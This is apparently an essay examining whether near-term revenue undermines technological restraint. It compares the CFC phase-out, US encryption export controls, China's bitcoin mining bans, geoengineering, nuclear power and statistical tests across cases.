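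The size of the ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss in 2026 to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

### Redirected revenue

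Most of the demand that CFCs had met continued after the phase-out. People still wanted refrigerators and air conditioners, and the same chemical companies supplied the new refrigerants. The largest producers therefore replaced much of their CFC revenue with sales of the substitutes.

Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices. It also set an end date for HCFC-22, because HCFCs destroy some ozone too. Small producers, especially in developing countries, often lacked the technology to make substitutes and lost the most. Investors couldn't have been sure in 1987 which companies would profit.

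The industry has since repeated the pattern with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and replaced many of the earlier chemicals, but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont backed a phase-down of HFCs too, and governments agreed to one in Kigali in 2016. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By then Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerants, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours lobbied the EPA to promote these products and hold back more environmentally friendly competitors. A seller that supports restraint may therefore try to steer it towards its own substitute, even if a better one exists.

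The CFC phase-out refutes the strong form of the claim, as usually stated, because it lastingly restrained companies that were already earning money from CFCs. A narrower claim would be that near-term revenue defeats restraint unless sellers can replace that revenue. This fits the behaviour of DuPont and the Chinese foam makers better, but it makes the size of the sellers' net loss more important than the date of their first sale. It also does not easily explain the aerosol ban, which DuPont fought and lost with no replacement to offer.

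## Encryption and cryptocurrency: restraint against growing sales

Governments have tried to limit both encryption and cryptocurrency, which are each called "crypto" for short. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cryptocurrency, such as bitcoin, is digital money that uses related mathematics to record who owns what without a bank. The two technologies raise different worries and have separate histories, but in both cases private companies were earning money while governments tried to restrict them. Unlike DuPont, those companies had no harmless substitute to sell. Both technologies also depend on software that anyone can copy, so restraint might have failed even without any sales.

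### Encryption as a weapon

Governments wanted to limit strong encryption so they could keep reading other people's messages. American intelligence agencies feared losing access to foreign communications, and police feared that criminals could evade wiretaps. The US government therefore treated most encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes two overlapping sets of controls, one run by the Department of Commerce and a stricter one run by the State Department.

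Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States. But a software company with foreign customers had to either make a weaker version for them or sell the weaker version to everyone.

The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries them all. The export limit was generally 40 bits until 1996, according to Computerwoche, and 56 bits for most customers after that. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long trying every key would take at that speed.

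| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> years |

By the late 1990s, therefore, the versions that American companies could freely export protected their customers from almost nobody with a moderate budget.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed Clipper, a telephone chip designed by the National Security Agency to provide strong encryption while still allowing government wiretaps. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone would send the chip's identifier and the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's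 key and listen.

Skoob's description of *Privacy on the Line*, a history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, mentions "a storm of protest" over civil liberties and the standard's restriction to hardware. Only two of about 320 public comments supported the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could prevent the police from recovering a key by forging the block of data needed to recover it. The receiving chip checked that block with a 16-bit code, which a random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 tries, so a computer could generate forgeries until one worked.

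According to a textbook from Packt, few foreign organisations wanted a product that the US government could open, and the government gave up on the Clipper chip. Manufacturers objected to Clipper even though it would have let them sell strong encryption. They had little reason to make a product that customers distrusted.

### How the export limits ended

The government then tried to get similar access by relaxing export rules for companies that cooperated. In October 1996 it offered to allow 56-bit exports if companies arranged within two years for someone to hold spare keys. An entry in EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* dismissed the offer as no serious change. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most commercial encryption to the department's control that December, so it no longer counted as a weapon.

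*Encryption Export Controls* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) describes how officials loosened the controls over the next few years. In 1998 they relaxed the rules for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, with weaker demands for spare keys. In September 1999 they announced that companies would be able to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. In October 2000 they simplified exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

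Vendors still needed the review, and Chalmers listed seven countries they could not sell to, including Iran and North Korea. But the government had given up its main aim of keeping strong encryption out of ordinary foreign products, so this restraint collapsed.

### Lost sales, foreign rivals and free code

In the mid-1990s, companies began selling web browsers and online shops that customers had to trust with their credit card numbers, which made weak encryption much more costly. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that the export controls would cost the US economy $35–96 billion over five years. The National Academies report had estimated lost sales more cautiously, at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year. The higher estimate included indirect effects, such as slower growth in industries that needed encryption, and it supported what software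 companies were already asking for. But even the lower estimate was enough to give a few rich companies ample reason to lobby.

The order of the exemptions also suggests that commercial pressure mattered. Banks got strong encryption first, followed by insurers and multinational companies, while private individuals abroad had to wait until 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* found that the final policy seemed to satisfy industry but privacy groups were still worried about surveillance. If civil-liberties campaigners had been the main influence, they would probably have been happier with the result.

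Foreign suppliers made the lost sales harder to justify. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. When an American company lost a sale to one of these suppliers, the buyer still got encryption. However, many of the foreign products had few users. The U.S. Department of Commerce still argued in 2001 that controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. Officials had an interest in defending their own controls, but their argument has merit. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so limits on a few large sellers can weaken protection for millions of people, even when stronger products are available.

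Free encryption software began to escape export controls before there was much online commerce. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then nobody could have withdrawn the program from circulation. In 1997 its supporters exported a newer version by printing the source code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. An Australian programmer also gave away Fortify, which restored full-strength encryption to the weakened export version of Netscape's browser.

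Court cases added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence for it. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew the decision that September to rehear the case. The government announced its new policy the same month. Officials may have wanted to avoid a final defeat. But the ruling concerned source code that people can read, while the new policy also freed the finished products that companies sold, so fear of the courts can't fully explain the change.

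Free code let anyone abroad who looked for strong encryption get it, which reduced the benefit of the controls. Online commerce raised the cost of the controls and gave them wealthy opponents. PGP shows that a technology can spread despite controls even without sales, but governments tolerated this for more than eight years and changed the law only after companies had a great deal to lose. This supports the weak form of the claim, though the government might have defended the controls for longer if they had still kept strong encryption from its adversaries.

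Governments still argue over access to encrypted messages and files. In 2025, Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for cloud backups after the British government demanded access.

### How bitcoin miners earn money

Cryptocurrency gives its users a quicker way to make money than encryption does, because the product can itself be sold. Bitcoin has no central bank to issue coins or approve payments. Instead, miners run machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by guessing. About every ten minutes, one miner wins, adds a batch of payments to the public record, and receives new coins and fees. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

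The network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines are competing. If the rewards are worth *R* dollars a day, a miner with hashrate *h* on a network with total hashrate *H* can expect to earn

$$R \times \frac{h}{H}$$

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) uses this fixed reward to explain why a ban in one country should move mining to others. If 38% of the world's mining machines shut down, *H* falls to 62% of its old value. Once the software lowers the puzzle's difficulty accordingly, every remaining miner earns about 60% more, which gives people in other countries an incentive to mine more.

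### China's bans

China was once the centre of bitcoin mining and trading. It may have accounted for more than 75% of trading at times, according to ChinaFile's *Is China the Future of Bitcoin, or Its Past?* (2017). *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) cites an estimate that the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin there cost two-thirds as much as in the United States.

The Chinese government tightened its rules on cryptocurrency over several years. In 2017 it banned companies from raising money by selling new digital coins, and stopped exchanges from trading bitcoin for Chinese currency. In early 2018 it told local officials to scale down mining by regulating power, land and taxes. These measures had limited success. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on both mining and trading, and provinces began to close mines.

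Two notices completed the ban that September. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* declared nearly all cryptocurrency business illegal, including online services that foreign exchanges offered to Chinese residents. It blamed trading for fraud, gambling and money laundering. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the other notice prohibited new cryptocurrency mines, stopped power companies from supplying miners, and described mining as using a lot of energy while contributing little to the economy. The government may also have had other motives, since it was tightening its control over electronic payments at the time.

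The Bitcoin network was paying out about 900 new bitcoins a day. At $40,000 each, Chinese miners' 44% share was worth about $16 million a day, or nearly $6 billion a year, before electricity costs. The government banned mining anyway. Liao, Xia and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that a February 2026 notice replaced the earlier one on trading but kept the bans on both trading and mining. It also forbids Chinese companies to issue cryptocurrencies through foreign subsidiaries without approval.

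A government has kept a ban on a profitable business for five years, which counts against the strong form of the claim. It counts less if a ban must be effective to qualify as restraint.

### Where the miners went

Researchers cannot directly observe where bitcoin miners are. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines and share the rewards, so researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked several pools which countries their miners' internet addresses came from. The centre's *Methodology* notes that these pools covered only 32–38% of the network and that miners can disguise their location by connecting through another country.

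The first three columns of figures below come from Cambridge. The last comes from Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, published by the mining company Luxor. That update also uses data on machine sales and software, so small differences between the two sources may not be meaningful.

| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
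| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

China's share had been falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019, so the ban doesn't explain the whole change. But the collapse in mid-2021 was real. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that the network's total hashrate fell by 38% in June, a drop that miners couldn't have caused by disguising their location. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how fast new batches of payments appear.

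Many of the machines left the country. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks carrying them across the border and mining companies in Kazakhstan receiving many calls from owners who needed somewhere to plug them in. Other machines went to North America in shipping containers. By late December 2021 the network had almost returned to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it reached a new high. Many miners stayed in Kazakhstan only temporarily, because power cuts led its government to raise taxes and pursue unregistered mines.

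Some miners stayed in China or came back. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that China's share jumped from zero to 22.3% in September 2021 alone. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines so quickly, so Cambridge's researchers think many miners had been operating secretly behind foreign internet addresses and then stopped bothering to use them. Four years later, cheap electricity and spare data centre space were still attracting miners, according to a news report that LexisNexis reposted as *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

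*The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR, 2021) reports that Chinese miners had a hashrate of 70.9 EH/s in May 2021. Philpot estimates about 115 EH/s for June 2026, which is 60% more despite the ban. But newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese mining probably doesn't use more power than it did in 2021.

Trading also continued. The exchange Huobi closed its mainland accounts, but the research company Chainalysis estimated that cryptocurrency worth $17 billion a month was still flowing to China in 2022, about half the previous year's level. In May 2023, customers in China traded $90 billion on the exchange Binance, according to figures in the South China Morning Post's *China’s crypto craving*. That sum counts the same coins each time they change hands, so it exaggerates how much money people had at stake. Both bans clearly reduced the activity they targeted but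 did not end it.

### Bans elsewhere and the American turn

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, when its electricity grid was under strain, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. An analyst quoted by Philpot thinks the state runs most of the country's mines and uses power that the grid can't deliver to anyone else. If so, the ban restrains private miners while the government keeps the business for itself.

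In February 2021, Nigeria's central bank tried to restrict cryptocurrency trading by ordering banks to close accounts that customers used for it. Nigerians traded directly with one another instead, and the central bank reversed the policy in December 2023. This restraint counts as a collapse by the standard used for the other cases.

The United States never banned cryptocurrency, but under President Biden its regulators sued several large exchanges. Cryptocurrency companies and their investors spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to support friendly candidates for Congress. After President Trump took office in 2025, regulators dropped several of the lawsuits. That July he signed a law that lets approved companies issue stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. By 2026 the American system was moving towards licences, which Liao and colleagues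 contrast with China's bans. Olson's theory predicts that a few rich companies would behave this way, and the case supports the weak form of the claim. But Trump's family sells its own cryptocurrencies, which gives him a reason to favour the industry that most presidents wouldn't have.

### Would it have escaped without the money?

Software can spread without anyone earning money from it, as PGP did and as bitcoin did at first. People ran the bitcoin software for most of 2009, when the coins had no market price. It is still free, and the Cambridge Judge Business School (2025) notes that anyone with a suitable device and an internet connection can run it. A government that wanted to erase either program would have to search every computer, whether or not anyone was selling it.

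Hardly anyone would move mining machines abroad for a hobby, however. Miners could get around the ban because their machines were movable, and they had a reason to do so because mining made money. Their response when mining became less profitable supports this. The price of bitcoin fell by about half between October 2025 and the middle of 2026, and the network's hashrate fell 12% below its peak as owners switched off older machines or turned their sites over to AI. In November 2026 the hashrate was lower than a year earlier for the first time in five years, according to RBC's *В Glassnode сравнили тренд в майнинге с исходом из Китая*. China's ban caused a much deeper fall, but the network recovered within months because mining was still just as profitable elsewhere.

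Miners' ability to move abroad may also have made China's ban easier to impose. A miner who could ship machines to Texas lost much less than the full value of the business, and so had less reason to fight the Chinese government. Moving abroad thus limited sellers' losses as a substitute would, but mining continued.

Mining machines are harder to copy than code. They use specialised chips, and one Chinese company, Bitmain, claimed to have made 70% of those in use worldwide in 2017. That gave the Chinese government a possible chokepoint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to use a similar one for AI chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. China didn't use its chokepoint, and its manufacturers went on selling mining machines abroad. The migration shows how easily miners can escape one country's ban, but not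 whether they could have escaped limits on the supply of machines.

CFC producers, encryption exporters and bitcoin miners were all earning money when governments restrained them. The time to revenue was therefore zero in each case and can't explain why only the limits on CFCs held. For CFCs, governments could inspect a few chemical factories and had a treaty that punished countries for staying out. With encryption and bitcoin, each government was mostly acting alone against something that people could copy or carry across a border.

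## Counts and comparisons across many technologies

Cloning, CFCs and the other well-known cases may not be typical. Several researchers have gathered larger collections of cases to learn how often people restrain technologies and what makes restraint work. None recorded how many years each technology was from its first sales, so the collections can't directly test whether time to revenue predicts restraint. But they add some important cases and show how easily a count can mislead.

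### Long lists of cases

Maas compiled the largest collection and drew on it for a Verfassungsblog essay. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delayed, restrained or abandoned technologies, and rates each for the strength of the restraint and for how well the case transfers to AGI. Maas describes these ratings as subjective and warns in a forum version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, that many cases need further analysis.

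Many of Maas's examples aren't restraint in the sense used here, because nobody held back over risk or ethics. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, though poor batteries explain it at least as well. English sawmills are more relevant to the claim. For centuries, investors avoided mechanised mills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Sawn timber had plenty of buyers, so if the story is right, the rumour of a ban was enough to keep investors out of a ready market.

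Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, was more pessimistic about restraint. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, a 2006 post on his blog The Technium, he looked for every large ban on a technology in the previous 1,000 years. He counted official bans by a nation, culture or religious group, left out local ones, and found about 40. Kelly concluded that bans are rare, hard to enforce and increasingly brief, and that they only postpone a technology.

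His evidence that bans are getting shorter is seriously flawed because his chart includes only bans that have ended. Suppose that bans have always lasted 50 years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year. A chart drawn in 2006 that left out bans still in force would show an average of about 47 years for bans that began in 1800, 23 years for those that began in 1950, and 8 years for those that began in 1990. It would omit the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1973 US ban on overland supersonic flight, because both were still in force.

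Some of the old bans are doubtful too. Kelly cites Ming China's three-century ban on ocean-going ships, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable. The bans targeted pirates and rebels and changed repeatedly.

Sandberg compared mostly successful bans with mostly unsuccessful ones. He found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. He drew these conditions from the cases they explain, so they need to be tested on new cases.

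Sandberg also observes that bans restrain commercial activity more easily than the technology, because businesses, unlike criminals, avoid lawsuits and legal uncertainty. He credits a 2006 US law, which stopped banks from processing payments to unlawful gambling websites, with preventing the growth of an online market aimed at Americans, although gamblers could get around the law. A large legal market has grown since states began to legalise sports betting in 2018. Businesses' caution is still a problem for the strong form of the claim. Revenue gives a company money to fight restrictions, but it also makes the company depend on banks, investors and customers, which a government can pressure.

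### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts studied fewer cases in more depth. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched related writing for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. They then picked promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three they investigated and estimates what people gave up.

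| Technology | Value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials for COVID-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a trial than from refusing it |

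Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the global benefit. But that benefit is diffuse, and any one actor would gain far less. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year on balance, a coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and might lose access to important markets.

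Restraint on geoengineering began unusually early. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject because it was taboo. The editor of a climate journal then broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but opponents stopped both.

**Nuclear power** is a harder case for the strong form, because some governments closed plants that were already selling electricity. Italy shut all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last were due to shut in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which shares its title with the geoengineering study, cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a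 year to power system operating costs and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and lower accident risk, was about $0.2 billion a year.

When nuclear plants closed, their owners lost money, but customers could get electricity from other sources, as they could when American coal plants closed. Restraint held in Italy and Germany, but France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so by the standard used for the other cases, restraint did not hold worldwide.

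**Challenge trials** test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials would have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Nobody ran a COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

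Pfizer and Moderna were then only months from very large sales, but a short delay cost them little. At a discount rate of 15%, waiting another month reduces the value of a steady income by about 1.2%, and the world would still need vaccines a month later. A company that ran a challenge trial, infecting volunteers in defiance of its regulators, could have lost its whole business. A forecaster who looked at time to revenue would still have expected both companies to push hard for such trials.

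In all three cases it is unclear who could have captured the value, and Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the cases for AI Impacts, treats this as the main weakness of the evidence. Most of the value in the table would have gone to society at large. Much of the gain from nuclear power, for example, would be better public health, which utilities can't charge for. He doesn't think the incentives were trivial, though, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and some officials have a duty to improve public health.

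### Has geoengineering become a business?

Two companies have tried to make money from geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. After its first launches, in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust Solutions, founded in 2023, is developing its own reflective particle, which it hopes to sell to governments. It raised $60 million in October 2025.

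Stardust makes the AI Impacts case study somewhat out of date. If governments pay for geoengineering and one company owns a particle they want, the payoff is no longer entirely diffuse, and that company has a reason to lobby. But Stardust's revenue still depends on governments deciding to go ahead, and $60 million is small compared with even the lowest estimate of what geoengineering would cost for one year. Make Sunsets has had customers since the beginning, but it launches far too few balloons to affect the climate.

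Opposition also remains strong. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) calls the European Union's approach to governing geoengineering mixed. The new companies have changed who has a stake in the technology, but no government is known to have deployed it yet.

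### How old industries delay new ones

Established sellers can also be a cause of restrictions, when a new technology threatens their business. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tried to measure how much this matters. In their model, producers of an old technology offer politicians money to regulate a rival that is about to arrive. The rival's producers can't make a counter-offer because they aren't in business yet. The politicians accept if the payment, *C*, is large enough:

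$$C \geq 2b(1-\beta) + S$$

Here *b* is the value to politicians of a period in office, *β* is lower when passing an unpopular rule makes them more likely to lose office, and *S* is the cost of getting the rule past courts and other checks. Lobbying should therefore work best under undemocratic governments and weak courts. It should fail everywhere if the new technology is so much better that people would choose it despite the regulation.

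This gave Comin and Hobijn a way to look for the effects of lobbying without observing it. If they were right, bad institutions would slow a technology that competed with a similar older one more than they slowed a technology with no close predecessor. They used data on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries from 1788 to 2001, including telephones per person and the share of merchant ships with engines. In simplified form, their regression is

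$$y_{ict} = \beta_1 R_{ct} + \beta_2 (P_i \times R_{ct}) + \text{controls}$$

Here *y* is how widely country *c* used technology *i* in period *t*, *R* describes the country's institutions, and *P* is 1 if the technology had a close predecessor and 0 if not. The controls include income, schooling and how each technology usually spreads. The coefficient *β*<sub>2</sub> measures the extra effect of institutions on technologies that could threaten an older industry.

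| Institution | Extra effect on technologies with a close predecessor | *t*-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Military government | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| Democracy, per point out of 10 | +0.14 | 3.84 |
| Effective courts, per point out of 10 | +0.11 | 2.98 |
| Legislature free of outside control, per point out of 3 | −0.23 | −1.73 |

The last result is significant only at the 10% level. For the technologies that Comin and Hobijn measured on a logarithmic scale, an effect of −0.69 means about half as much use.

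In an earlier version of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Comin and Hobijn conclude that lobbying accounts for 50% of the variation in how far technologies with predecessors had spread. They get this figure by comparing a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If the dispersion is a standard deviation, the correct share is closer to a quarter. The abstract of the published version gives no percentage and describes the effects as "quantitatively important".

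The results depend on which technologies are counted as having close predecessors. In an intermediate draft of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) explain their choices by how much each technology raised productivity. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they treat it as having no close predecessor. The telephone sped up comparable tasks by a factor of less than three, so they count the telegraph as its competitor. The results changed little when they dropped any one technology. But when they relied only on changes over time within each country, the extra effects of military government and democracy were no longer statistically significant.

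The study supports one premise of the weak form, that a technology without sales has few defenders. It also shows that revenue from an existing product can lead to restrictions on a competing one, as when the dairy industry helped keep margarine illegal in Canada from 1886 to 1949. Few such rules would count as restraint because they protect profits more than the public, although industries often defend them as being in the public interest. Since all 20 technologies eventually spread, the study measures delay and cannot show how often a ban lasts.

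### Scoring the histories

The next table scores the cases from the earlier sections, with encryption and cryptocurrency counted separately.

| Case | Time to revenue | Size of market | Who captures it | Substitute | Stigma | Easy to detect? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Years | Small | Clinics | IVF, donor eggs or sperm | Strong | No | Held |
| Embryo editing | Years | Under $12 million a year for disease in the US, perhaps far more for enhancement | Clinics and start-ups | Embryo screening | Moderate | No | Held, with one known breach |
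| Gain-of-function research | No sales expected | Almost none | Nobody; benefits are diffuse | Safer experiments, for some purposes | Growing | No | Leaked |
| Supersonic flight over land | At least 5 years | Disputed, probably unprofitable | Aircraft makers and airlines | Slower jets | Little | Yes | Held |
| CFCs | Zero | About $1 billion a year | A few chemical companies | Other chemicals and methods | Little | Mostly | Held |
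| Encryption exports | Zero | At least hundreds of millions a year in lost sales | Software companies | None | Little | No | Collapsed |
| Cryptocurrency mining in China | Zero | Nearly $6 billion a year | Miners | None, but miners could move | Little | Partly | Leaked |

Some of these scores are debatable. The 2014 pause in funding gain-of-function research held on its own terms, but the wider effort counts as "leaked" because similar work stayed lawful elsewhere. The US ban on supersonic flight also bound only one country, but it counts as "held" because it was a rule about American airspace. A stricter scorer might judge both by what happened worldwide.

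### How little seven cases can prove

Restraint held in three of the four cases where revenue was distant or absent, and in one of the three where sellers were already earning money. That is the pattern the weak form predicts, but it could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this favourable to the claim if timing made no difference. There are 35 ways to choose which four of the seven cases held. In 12 of them, three of the four are slow-revenue cases, and in one, all four are. So

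$$p = \frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{3}{1}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{3}{0}}{\binom{7}{4}} = \frac{12+1}{35} \approx 0.37$$

The p-value of 0.37 means that a pattern this strong would turn up more than a third of the time even if revenue timing were irrelevant. It does not mean that the claim has a 37% chance of being false. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than luck. Small differences in what is counted or how it is scored change the p-value a lot.

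| Version | Slow-revenue cases that held | Fast-revenue cases that held | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.37 |
| Gain-of-function research rescored as held | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.14 |
| Geoengineering added as held | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.29 |
| Germany's nuclear closures added as held | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Both of these added | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 |
| Perfect fit: gain-of-function research held, CFCs did not | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.03 |

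With seven cases, only a perfect fit would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true rate of restraint were 75% when revenue is distant and 33% when it is near, a study would need roughly 20 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, it would need about 150 of each, or 300 in total, which is nearly twice as many as Maas has listed.

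The availability of a good substitute fits the seven cases better than time to revenue does. Restraint held in all four cases with a good substitute and in none of the other three, which gives *p* = 1/35, or about 0.03. But whoever scored the substitutes already knew the outcomes. If the safer experiments available to gain-of-function researchers count as a substitute, *p* rises to 0.14. Testing five predictors on the same seven cases also carries up to a 14% chance of finding at least one perfect fit by luck. The comparison is a reason to test substitutes on new cases, but it is too weak to settle which explanation is right.

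### Forgotten failures and famous successes

More cases would not help if the way people find them distorts the sample. Maas points out that a weapon a committee rejected is harder to remember than one somebody built, and may appear only in a footnote or in no public record. The forgotten technologies are probably the ones people dropped earliest, long before any sales. Leaving them out would make early restraint look rarer than it is, which biases a count against the weak form.

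Choosing famous cases has less predictable effects. Journalists and historians write about fights between governments and rich industries whichever side wins, so CFCs and encryption are both well documented, but they rarely write about a small company that quietly obeyed a new safety rule. Technologies with vivid dangers are also more likely to become famous, and they may be easier to restrain for reasons unrelated to money.

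AI Impacts deliberately collected cases of successful restraint, which is a sensible way to show that people sometimes resist temptation, but it can't show what makes them succeed. For example, even if scientists supported most of the successful attempts, they might also have supported most of the failed ones. Comin and Hobijn's data have the opposite problem because they include only technologies that became important.

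### When a ban keeps revenue away

Restraint can also cause the lack of revenue that people later use to explain it. American nuclear power is the clearest example. AI Impacts reports that US reactors begun in the late 1970s cost 9 times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. It attributes most of the increase to stricter safety rules, some of which changed while plants were under construction.

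Technologies usually get cheaper by a fixed proportion each time the total amount built doubles, as solar power has. If nuclear construction costs had fallen by 20% with each doubling, four doublings would have cut them by 59%. Korzekwa argues that restrictions and public opposition interrupted this process from about 1970. With fewer plants to build, companies had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs then discouraged further orders.

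Investors in new nuclear reactors now risk long delays and large cost overruns. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late and cost nearly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. At a discount rate of 15%, a seven-year delay alone cuts the present value of a plant's income by about 65%.

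Whether American nuclear power supports the weak form therefore depends on the date from which it is scored. Somebody scoring it today might record distant revenue, poor profits and successful restraint, and count it in favour. But companies were already building and selling reactors when the protests began in the 1960s, so scoring it from that date makes it evidence against the claim.

Restraint probably doesn't explain the whole increase in cost. Reactor construction became more expensive in most countries after 1970, though not in South Korea, where it costs about a quarter as much as in the United States. Alvarez & Marsal count more than 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C in England, and poor management can raise costs under any rules. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, a blog post by a supporter of nuclear power, instead emphasises competition from solar panels and batteries,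 which became much cheaper while nuclear power did not. But restraint may partly explain that difference too, since companies kept building solar panels in huge numbers and almost stopped building reactors.

Demand for reactors is now returning. *The axis of US decline* describes a 5-gigawatt order from Amazon and a 1.2-gigawatt deal between Meta and the reactor company Oklo, both to secure electricity for AI. If regulators relax their rules before these reactors earn any revenue, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the companies' money or because the rules had been too strict.

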